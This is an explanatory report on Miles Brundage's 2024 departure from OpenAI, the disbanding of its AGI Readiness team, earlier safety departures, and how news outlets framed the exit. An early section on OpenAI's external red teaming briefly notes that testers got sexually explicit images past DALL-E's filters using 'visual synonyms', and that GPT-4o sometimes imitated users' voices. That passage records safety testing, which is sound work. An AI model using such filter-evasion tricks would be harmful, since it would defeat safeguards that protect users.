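# Miles Brundage's exit from OpenAI and the end of its AGI Readiness team, as TechCrunch and other outlets reported it

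## Brundage's work at OpenAI and the departures before October 2024

On 23 October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that his team, AGI Readiness, would disband and its staff would move to other groups. He had advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI, and he said on leaving that neither was. OpenAI had disbanded another safety team that May and had also lost many safety researchers and several executives during the year.

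AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the technology OpenAI set out to build. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article on Brundage's exit, quotes the company's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage called AGI an overloaded phrase because it suggests a single line that AI either has or has not crossed. He used "ready for AGI" more loosely, to mean ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle such systems from the world's readiness to manage them, and counted regulation of OpenAI as part of the world's readiness.

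### Policy research inside an AI company

According to the biography on his website, Brundage earned an undergraduate degree in political science, worked for two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, and then began a doctorate in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology at Arizona State University. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018. He joined OpenAI in 2018 and finished his doctorate the following year.

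At OpenAI Brundage started out as a researcher on the Policy team, went on to run the company's policy research, and ended up as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He highlighted his teams' work on the external red teaming programme, the first several system cards (reports on risks, tests and safeguards that OpenAI issues with a model), and a number of published papers.

External red teaming means asking outsiders to attack a system to find out how it fails. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the practice at OpenAI to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company first picks testers suited to the risks it wants to examine. For GPT-4 it wanted people who knew the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 it cared more about misleading pictures and bias. It then decides which version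 of the model the testers will get, gives them instructions and an interface, and turns their findings into repeatable tests.

Choosing which version to test involves a trade-off. Testers who get an early model without safeguards can see what it is capable of, but the model will have changed by release. If they wait for the finished product, they can see every safeguard in place, but the public will already have it. Some testers got sexually explicit pictures past DALL-E's filters by using what the paper calls visual synonyms, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch. Others discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversation.

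The claim that Brundage's team started this programme comes from Brundage himself. *Miles Brundage*, a profile from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where he is a fellow, also credits a team he managed, but such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects. The red teaming paper offers a little corroboration, since one of its four authors is Pamela Mishkin, who led the economic research group within AGI Readiness.

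The published papers argued, among other things, for giving governments more power over companies like OpenAI. In July 2023 Brundage co-wrote a paper on the most capable AI models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It had 24 authors, several of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The paper proposed a process for setting safety standards, a requirement that developers register with and report to regulators, and some means of enforcing the standards, possibly licences. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

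Brundage had a larger part in the second paper, as one of its primary authors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that by monitoring and controlling access to chips, governments can see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial uses, or enforce a ban. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, and only a handful of firms control key steps in making them. A government can deny chips to a buyer and measure how much computing power a buyer has. Large computing clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The authors discuss an international registry of AI chips and compulsory reporting of large training runs, but they disagreed about which measures, if any, were desirable, and they warned of threats to privacy and of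 concentrating power in too few hands.

Brundage's staff organised tests and studied AI's effects on society, and he told OpenAI's leadership where he saw gaps. Technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend by changing how engineers train and check them, belonged to other groups, above all the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described that team's task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and set out a four-year plan to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it work out how to align systems far beyond human ability. When OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness, it lost an internal adviser on safety and policy, rather than a technical research team like the one it had lost in May.

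### The departures of 2024

In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and Brundage was among the first to sign, according to Obsolete. Altman came back within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-leader of Superalignment, who never resumed work at the office.

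Sutskever formally resigned in the middle of May 2024, and his co-leader Jan Leike followed within days. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it would reassign them and was disbanding the team, which had existed for less than a year.

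Leike also complained that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to the problem they were working on, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that share. Requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets routinely failed. One source said these problems dated from the team's beginnings, not from the quarrel over Altman, as the others said.

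It is clear that the team was short of computing power, but less clear that OpenAI broke its pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%, so the company could have meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team alone, and it expected many teams to contribute. Still, it had named Superalignment as its main bet, and it closed the team in the first year, which makes it hard to argue that it kept its word. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that they needed to keep raising the level of their safety work, and they emphasized rigorous testing of models in development.

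In the same week, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an exit agreement forbidding them, for life, to criticise the company. According to the passage of the report reproduced by Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, and anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was most of what OpenAI had paid them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign and shared the details with Vox.

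Altman said that he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Within days, Gizmodo relayed a second Vox report, based on leaked documents, that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature weakens his claim of ignorance but does not prove that he had read the clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company released most former employees from the obligation, except those whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, and committed to removing the wording from future exit papers.

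Silence from someone who left OpenAI under its old non-disparagement terms is weak evidence that they were content. Brundage left five months after the company had promised to drop those terms, so they probably don't explain the friendly tone of his farewell.

In June a group of current and former employees published an open letter about the lack of oversight of AI companies and of protection for whistleblowers. In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to a job on AI reasoning. He had run the Preparedness team, which tracked and helped protect against catastrophic risks from the most capable models. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would keep working on safety in the new role, according to CNBC's report, which NBC DFW carried as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Obsolete, however, wrote that his former responsibilities went to another team and in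 effect lost priority.

In early August, co-founder John Schulman left for the rival company Anthropic, and Brockman began a leave of absence. On 26 August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a report for Fortune, said that "nearly half" of the people working on AGI safety had gone. The figure came from one person, Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that about 30 people had been doing this work and about 16 remained, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. Later articles about Brundage repeated the figure, usually without giving its source.

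The figure was an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, given four months after he had left. The article does not explain how he counted or exactly whom he included, so it is unclear whether the 30 included policy staff such as Brundage's. OpenAI gave no figure of its own, but a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. The estimate does have some support. Goldman named ten researchers who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and if Kokotajlo counted all of them, they account for most of the drop of 14. He also said he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company.

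Later reports repeated the figure less accurately. By late September, Fortune (2024) was reporting that half of OpenAI's "AI safety staff" had left, a larger category that would include people who work on the safety of current products. In October, Obsolete kept the narrower category but wrote "more than half", citing Fortune without mentioning Kokotajlo. Fourteen of 30 is slightly less than half, so "around half" is a fair rounding but "more than half" is wrong.

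Kokotajlo conceded that he could not speak for everyone who left, but he said people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Brundage would later cite limits on publishing among his own reasons for leaving. Goldman also reported that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the concern with AGI risk was overblown. Someone who agrees with them will not find a shrinking AGI safety staff very alarming.

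Chief technology officer Mira Murati, head of research Bob McGrew and vice president of research Barret Zoph also announced their departures, all on the same day in September. Articles on Brundage often list these exits alongside those of the safety researchers, but the two sets of departures are not obviously connected. Kahn's sources had said that McGrew told the Superalignment team its requests for computing power had been turned down, and that Murati was involved in those decisions. The exits do show how much the company's leadership had changed. Only three of the eleven founders remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave.

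NBC DFW reported that OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round in early October, at a valuation of $157 billion, and arranged a further $4 billion in credit. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. The board was also considering turning OpenAI into a for-profit business. According to the reports that Obsolete cites, OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation, which can pay investors but also commits itself to a public purpose, and it had to make the change to keep the $6.6 billion.

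Jeffrey Wu, one of the researchers on Goldman's list, told Vox in September that the original non-profit seemed to have lost its power and that its mission seemed to have been reinterpreted to suit profit. Brundage had a milder version of this concern in 2019, when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm. He wrote then that the news had worried him because the non-profit status "was part of what attracted me", but that he had come to accept the change after looking into the details and finding that many of his colleagues had already raised the same concern.

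## What Brundage announced on 23 October 2024

Brundage announced on X on Wednesday, 23 October 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI and that Friday would be his last day. He posted screenshots of a message to his colleagues and linked to a long Substack essay in question-and-answer form. His explanation for leaving did not mention OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit business. He called advising the executives and board "essentially my dream job", and recalled staying up all night in December 2015, when OpenAI was announced, to write down his thoughts about it.

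Brundage thanked 29 people for comments on earlier versions of the essay, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but stressed that the views were his own. Because Altman had a chance to comment, the essay is weaker evidence of what Brundage privately thought of OpenAI. Still, it contains at least one disagreement with Altman. Brundage argued against a race between democratic and autocratic countries to build advanced AI, while Altman, according to Obsolete, was among the powerful people pushing for one with China.

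### Three reasons for leaving

Brundage had concluded that he could influence AI more from outside the industry. He gave three reasons and declined to rank them, because they were related and each had played some part.

Brundage first cited opportunity cost. His job left him no time for several topics he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if he did it outside industry. He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, now that OpenAI was so prominent and its output went through review from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policies, though he had not always agreed with the company's stance. But he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

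Brundage did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked or changed, so it is unclear whether he was complaining of refusals, edits or delays. Delay was probably part of it, since he expected to share his findings faster than was possible in industry. He thought the term AGI too binary, and his team had been working on a framework of "levels of AI". He hoped that he and OpenAI could publish something on it before long. OpenAI's scale, as The Decoder described it, has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

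His second reason was bias. Brundage had tried to be impartial about OpenAI, but he was sure he had not entirely succeeded, because it is difficult to judge an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also wrote that the public is "right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of financial conflicts of interest.

He particularly wanted people to believe him about the pace of AI. He thought that capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act with more urgency, but people often dismiss this as hype when it comes from someone at an AI company. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI progress wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, since many of the right policies did not depend on exact dates. He had since changed his mind because he thought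 most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He would lose access to some inside information by leaving, but he thought that enough was public to make the case, and that the models inside the labs were not far ahead of those anyone could use.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could work on the world's readiness more effectively from outside. He did not publish his list of gaps or say whether the leadership had acted on it.

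### Ready, and on track to be ready

In the essay's most quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. He qualified this claim in two ways.

Brundage wrote in his essay that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. This is only his impression of their views, but he probably had grounds for it, because Altman had commented on the essay before it was published.

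He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He wrote that whether OpenAI and the world were on track depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI's capabilities turned out and how difficult it was to make AI safe. He saw recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction. He did not give an overall answer, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

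Brundage did not give a date for AGI, but he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the next few years at most. Because that left little time to set up entirely new institutions, he was more interested in what governments could do with their existing legal powers and in how the European Union would implement the AI Act it had already passed. Someone who expects slower progress could agree that nobody was ready in 2024 without being very worried.

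Brundage also said he did not expect companies to solve the problem by themselves, because what is good for a company is not always good for society, though regulation can narrow the difference. He said competition makes things worse because companies struggle to prove to one another that they are being careful. Each assumes that its rivals will cut corners, or will promise not to and then change their minds, which gives it a reason to cut corners too. He accepted that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but thought it irresponsible to assume they would be enough, particularly for risks that are new, diffuse, or unlikely but enormous. He added that he was not talking about OpenAI specifically.

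### The end of the team

Brundage used almost the same two sentences in his essay and in his message to colleagues to explain what would happen to AGI Readiness. Pamela Mishkin's Economic Research team would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff would join other teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam was building.

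OpenAI (2024) had named Chatterji its first chief economist the day before, on 22 October, to lead research on how AI would affect growth and jobs, longer-term labour market trends, and the economic effects of building AI infrastructure. He was a business professor at Duke University who had overseen the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act for the Biden White House. His remit overlapped heavily with the work of Mishkin's group, so it made sense to put them together. Brundage wrote that Economic Research had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", which suggests that the team had begun to break up before his announcement.

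Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. He also did not say how many there were or which projects Achiam would take. Altman had announced Achiam's team a month earlier, on 25 September, the same day that Murati said she was leaving. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which reported the team's closure in early 2026.

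Brundage did not explain why OpenAI was dissolving AGI Readiness instead of finding it a new head. OpenAI gave no reasons either, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*. It is therefore unclear whether the company saw no point in keeping the team once Brundage had decided to go, or had already planned to break it up, which would have given him another reason to leave. He described leaving as his own decision, and the earlier separation of Economic Research is consistent with both possibilities.

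### Advice to those who stayed

Brundage did not want his colleagues to follow him out. He wrote that in many or most cases people should work at OpenAI, because it was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do. He especially recommended work on safety and security, but thought people who built products or made the models more capable could also use their influence to push the company in a safer direction. He thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere, although OpenAI still needed some people inside to argue for good policies. He wrote that he was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes."

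Brundage cared about culture because, with little regulation, people at the frontier companies made most of the important decisions themselves, and every launch set a precedent. He was more urgent about this in his message to colleagues, which Obsolete published in full after having the chatbot Claude transcribe the screenshots, than in his essay. He told them that OpenAI had limited time to improve its culture and processes before it had to handle incredibly powerful AI. He asked for rigorous decisions about what the company released and about how it used its models internally, which he expected to become increasingly important.

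He also asked staff to speak up, saying OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". He told them they had an obligation to say how the company could do better, even when it was hard, while being kind and respectful. Some colleagues had told him they were sad he was leaving and had appreciated his willingness to raise concerns. He thought this assumed that objecting has bad consequences for the objector and that not everyone can do it. He said people almost always overestimate those consequences.

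Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, reported the assumption as a "prevailing sentiment" at the company and left out Brundage's reply. This makes his encouragement read as an accusation. Still, the colleagues' remarks are some evidence that people at OpenAI found it hard to object. Brundage did not say how many had spoken to him, or that the company had punished anyone. He may also have underestimated how hard it was for others to speak up, since a senior adviser whose job was to point out gaps to the board could raise concerns more easily than a junior researcher.

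### His plans and OpenAI's offer

Brundage intended to start or join a non-profit and to combine research on AI policy with advocacy. He had never started a non-profit before, and he used the essay to ask for co-founders, staff and organisations that might host him. He later started one, which launched on 15 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He didn't want to limit himself to research because he thought some good policies already existed and lacked only attention or political will. For example, he wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think more clearly about AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that someone in government would know what happened to advanced chips after export.

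He listed six research interests and expected to narrow them down, perhaps to one or two. He wanted to measure and forecast AI progress, and to explain it in ways that would get policymakers to act. On regulating frontier AI, he was interested in how companies could prove that their systems were safe without revealing valuable or dangerous information, a problem that also makes arms control agreements difficult. He wanted to study AI's economic effects, including how governments should tax it and how society might cope if people no longer had to work for a living. He also wanted to speed up beneficial uses of AI, and worried about a growing gap between what free and paying users could get. He planned to continue his work on governing computing power. The last topic was what he called "AI grand strategy", the big picture of how to make AI benefit everyone. One question was how to weigh having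 many developers, which makes it harder for anyone to gain too much power, against having a few, which would concentrate the available safety talent.

OpenAI offered to support the new organisation with funding, early access to its models and API credits, which pay for using the models through a programming interface. It assured Brundage that it would not ask to review the work before publication. That addressed his complaint about publishing, but it addressed his worry about bias less well, because an organisation that relies on OpenAI's money has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody there reads its drafts. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, since doing so "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence." He planned to decide with his future colleagues, weighing the damage to their independence against the research that the support would make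 possible. *The Launch of AVERI* later named no AI developer among the funders of Brundage's non-profit, though OpenAI was one of five companies that had offered it API credits.

He expected critics to question his independence on other grounds. Some would think he was too sympathetic to industry after six years at OpenAI. Others would point to his many connections with effective altruists, although he had criticised the movement and did not consider himself a member.

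An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry", according to the report that NBC DFW carried. The spokesperson thanked him for his contributions, said independent research would give him a chance to have a wider impact, and expected him to keep raising the quality of policymaking in industry and government. The statement did not address the end of his team or his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI.

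## How TechCrunch and other outlets framed the exit

TechCrunch, an American technology and start-up news site, reported the exit on 23 October 2024 under the headline "Longtime policy researcher Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI". This account relies on the headline alone.

TechCrunch led with Brundage, his field and his long service. McKay did the same in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*. CNBC led with the team. Its headline, as NBC DFW carried it, began "OpenAI disbands another safety team" and then mentioned the resignation. Fortune and Business Insider presented the exit as one of a series. Meyer's Fortune headline had OpenAI losing "yet another AI safety expert", and Rafieyan's in Business Insider began "Another safety researcher". The CNBC, Fortune and Business Insider headlines all use the word "another" and omit Brundage's name.

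CNBC arguably picked the bigger news, the team's closure. People leave companies all the time, but a company less often closes the team that advises its board on whether the company is ready for its own product. TechCrunch's headline did not mention the closure. In March 2025, TechCrunch again put Brundage's policy job in a headline, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. But that article did mention the end of AGI Readiness, alongside "a string of AI safety and policy researchers" leaving for rivals, though Brundage did not join one.

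### Was AGI Readiness a safety team?

CNBC's headline called the group a "safety team", but its opening sentence correctly described a team that advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were. Rafieyan likewise wrote first of a "safety researcher" and then of "a senior policy advisor". Quartz described the team's advisory work without calling it a safety team. heise online called it a "consulting team" in its headline and an "advisory board" just below, which makes a group of employees sound like outside experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* gave the group the most hands-on safety role, describing it as "responsible for developing safeguards" around advanced AI.

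There is a case for the "safety" label. Brundage counted red teaming and system cards among his teams' work, and both deal with how a model could do harm. If "safety" covers everyone whose job is to reduce the harm AI might do, the label fits most of his team, though it is a stretch to include the economists who had belonged to it until recently.

But journalists covering OpenAI had been using the word "safety" more narrowly. In its August report on departures, Fortune (2024) defined AGI safety as "techniques" for keeping a future AGI from posing catastrophic danger. That definition fits the Superalignment team's work, not AGI Readiness's. By calling AGI Readiness "another" safety team, CNBC implied that OpenAI had now closed two groups of the same kind. "Safety policy team" would have been accurate.

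In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) still listed AGI Readiness as one of three "safety structures" that the company had taken apart, along with Superalignment and the Preparedness team. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded Preparedness, but it didn't dispute the inclusion of AGI Readiness.

### The reporting against Brundage's own words

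The Decoder reported that Brundage expressed "serious concerns about this development", meaning the shutdown of his team, but his essay doesn't support that. The Decoder cites his line that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready, which he wrote in answer to a question about how OpenAI and the world were doing. He discussed the team under a separate question, in two sentences about who would go where, and gave no opinion on the shutdown. He may have been unhappy about it in private.

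The Decoder also reported, citing critics of Altman, that the closures of AGI Readiness and Superalignment suggested either that OpenAI no longer thought advanced AI was close or that it was being irresponsible about safety. OpenAI may instead have thought that the new chief economist and the Mission Alignment team could do the same work, or that an advisory group built around one adviser made little sense without him. Acting on either belief could still have been a mistake, but it would not mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about AGI or stopped caring about safety.

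heise online wrote that Brundage "takes a stand" against OpenAI's efforts to become profit-oriented. He did not mention those efforts. Both heise and The Decoder also had him warning that AI companies have financial reasons to resist regulation. He did write about companies' conflicts of interest, but the claim about resisting oversight is much closer to the employees' open letter of June. CNBC quoted that letter in its story on Brundage, and heise says it was working from CNBC's report, so heise probably mixed up the two. The Decoder may have done the same, though it doesn't name its source.

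Fortune's account of the publishing limits is closer to the original. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's phrase "have become too much" suggests that things had got worse, but he attributed this to the scrutiny that came with OpenAI's prominence, and did not say that anyone had tightened the rules or told him what to say. Meyer also left out that Brundage had helped write the rules and thought some limits reasonable, which makes his complaint about working at a prominent company read as an accusation of censorship.

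Both Meyer and Obsolete connected the complaint to Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023. Altman had earlier objected to a paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, and Obsolete says he reportedly tried to get her off the board over it. The episode is decent evidence that Altman disliked such criticism in print, but poor evidence about publication review, because Toner was a director who worked elsewhere and Altman complained after her paper had come out.

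Meyer also trimmed a quotation from Brundage, who had written that "companies and governments" would not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, and had added in brackets that this was not specifically about OpenAI. Meyer presented it as a complaint about AI companies in general, which is fair to OpenAI but leaves out governments. CNBC's summary of the three reasons is mostly accurate, but it omits the qualification that Brundage had done "much of" what he set out to do, which Quartz kept.

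### Why he left

Some writers suspected that Brundage had reasons he did not give. Meyer theorized that OpenAI had gradually hired other people to do parts of his job. Silicon Valley calls it "getting layered" when a fast-growing company brings in senior staff and early employees' roles shrink. According to Meyer, Brundage had once worked on safety testing methods and on how countries should govern AI, but by the end he dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI. OpenAI had hired Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, to lead its outreach to governments, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, as vice president of global affairs. Meyer wrote that Brundage had lost some of his near-term policy research to them, and that losing his economists to Ronnie Chatterji may have been "a final straw".

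The economists did move, and Brundage wanted to keep studying AI's economic effects after he left. But Meyer gave no source for his claim that the role had narrowed, and Brundage had not answered his request for comment. Outreach to governments is different from policy research, so it isn't obvious that Makanju took over any of Brundage's work. Brundage also used "AGI readiness" to cover increasingly capable AI of every sort, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive focus on superhuman systems.

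Chatterji's appointment became public only the day before Brundage's essay, which many people had already read in draft, so the announcement can't have prompted his decision. But he could easily have known about the plan for weeks. Meyer's theory is plausible as a contributing cause and compatible with everything Brundage wrote.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, instead linked the exit to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. He found it "hard not to think" that the plan had something to do with the timing, and pointed to Brundage's worries about the for-profit arm in 2019. Those worries are weak evidence, since Brundage got over them and stayed for another five years. The timing is weak evidence too, because so much happened at the company that autumn that it would fit almost any explanation.

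Lovely also quoted a pseudonymous X user on Brundage's claim to have told the executives and board "a fair amount" about the gaps. The user doubted that Brundage had run out of things to say about AI policy, and concluded that he had stopped because nobody was listening. That could be true, and it would fit his warning to colleagues about the company's culture. But Brundage had given a simpler reason for stopping, that he could now do more from outside.

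Lovely's most interesting suggestion about the tone of the farewell is that a safety researcher who leaves because the company gives the work too little priority may have a reason not to say so. Public criticism puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other careful people from taking jobs there. This matters little if the leadership will never change, since those people would have achieved nothing anyway. But a departing employee who believes the leadership can change has a reason to avoid driving such people away, because a few conscientious employees at the company that builds AGI first might matter enormously.

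Brundage clearly held some of the beliefs that Lovely's theory requires, since he thought staff culture mattered and urged people to work at OpenAI. Lovely called this "indirect evidence" and acknowledged that Brundage might simply have had few complaints. In that case he would have written much the same essay, so its friendliness doesn't support the theory. Even if Lovely is right, Brundage must have believed that OpenAI could still improve, which makes his exit a weaker condemnation of the company than Leike's.

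Brundage was willing to criticise OpenAI later. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that in March 2025 he publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" about its 2019 launch of the language model GPT-2. He was objecting to a document that did not exist when he resigned, so his criticism is weak evidence of what he was holding back in October. He had also said he was leaving partly to speak more freely.

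Brundage's own account of why he left remains the best supported. He gave colleagues and the public the same basic explanation, and he went on to found a non-profit, as he had said he might. His farewell letter may have left things out, but the other explanations rest on inference, and all of them are compatible with his stated reasons.

### Protest and departure

Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, later argued over whether exits like Brundage's were protests. In *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, one commenter thought that only one or two safety staff had ever quit a leading lab to protest against poor safety policies. Another replied that about six people had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departures. The second commenter conceded that these people might not have left in protest, but said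 they "definitely used their leaving to protest", and named Brundage among recent leavers who had left with a big public message.

The sceptic answered that Brundage's stated reasons did not include safety policies. The other commenter agreed, but thought Brundage's harsh words about OpenAI in later blog posts made the connection clear, while admitting that this involved "some tea-leaf reading". The evidence from October 2024 supports the sceptic. Brundage told people that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, but he said the same of every other frontier lab and recommended the company as a place to work, so his statement looks more like a serious warning than a protest.

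The thread also gives reasons for caution about what people say when they leave. One participant had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough, and reported that most had never criticised those employers directly. Usually they had found the job very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another user pointed out that anyone who leaves over poor performance has an incentive to cite safety instead, because it sounds better. A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. An outsider would probably have assumed that all of these people left over safety.

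### What a list of departures can show

Meyer placed Brundage's exit in a "string" of resignations, many of them "either explicitly or likely related" to OpenAI's changing attitude to safety. Leike made the link explicit when he said that he and the leadership had "reached a breaking point". Meyer noted that Murati often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team, and that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. These are good reasons to worry about safety at OpenAI, but they don't establish why Murati left. The article also covered Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August because he believed that OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did more harm than good.

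Lovely looked at four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there, though he may have counted some people twice. He admitted that this "doesn't mean a ton", since five years is a very long time at a start-up. He was less careful when he observed, as if it were a sign of upheaval, that the people who had rallied behind Altman in November 2023 were now a minority of the company. OpenAI had grown from 770 employees to 1,700 in the meantime, so more than half the staff would have been new even if no one had left.

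These articles don't report how quickly OpenAI's other employees were leaving or how many safety researchers it had hired, and both figures are needed to show that it was driving away safety staff in particular. Even so, Kokotajlo's estimate of the losses is high enough to suggest a real problem, and Leike described at least part of it in his complaints. Brundage's exit adds little evidence of that problem, because he did a different job and gave different reasons for leaving.

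When Brundage left, OpenAI lost someone who had often raised concerns inside the company, whether he went in anger or to write papers. The closure of his team is also better evidence about OpenAI than his resignation is, because he chose to leave but the company decided not to replace him.

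## What became of the team's work and of Brundage's plans

OpenAI lost at least one more policy researcher after it closed AGI Readiness. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left within weeks. She told colleagues on Slack that, with Brundage and the team gone, she could not see a place to "continue doing this kind of work internally" and thought she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside.

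Campbell had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API and later moved to policy research. She studied tests for dangerous capabilities, how to govern AI agents, and whether AI systems might be sentient. She was glad OpenAI had supported such "neglected, slightly weird" research. But changes over the previous year had unsettled her, and she asked colleagues to take seriously the possibility that the company's approach to safety would not be enough for vastly more powerful systems.

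Brundage had written that his remaining staff would join other teams, but Campbell did not expect her work to continue there. Unlike Brundage, she gave the team's closure as a reason for leaving. Her subjects were unusual, though, and colleagues with more conventional ones may have settled in easily.

Steven Adler, whose last work at OpenAI was on AGI readiness, also left. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed how the company's commitments to safety testing had eroded.

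### Mission Alignment and its successors

The Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to take over some of Brundage's projects, lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

Accounts of what the mission alignment team did differ. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* similarly said that the team explained the mission and AI's effects to employees and the public, but added that it checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. Panda's (2026) *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* connected the team's purpose to the company's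 AI models, which makes it sound more like a technical safety group.

The evidence best supports the first description, of a small team that explained and promoted OpenAI's mission. Panda was relaying Platformer's report, which describes no work on models. The team's name may have caused the confusion, since "alignment" usually refers to technical research. Checking OpenAI's operations against its mission would have been closer to Brundage's old job, but only Data Phoenix mentions the team doing this.

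Achiam's team mainly explained OpenAI's mission, so it was an odd place to send projects on whether the company was ready for AGI. Because Brundage never named those projects, outsiders can't tell whether the team finished them, passed them on or dropped them.

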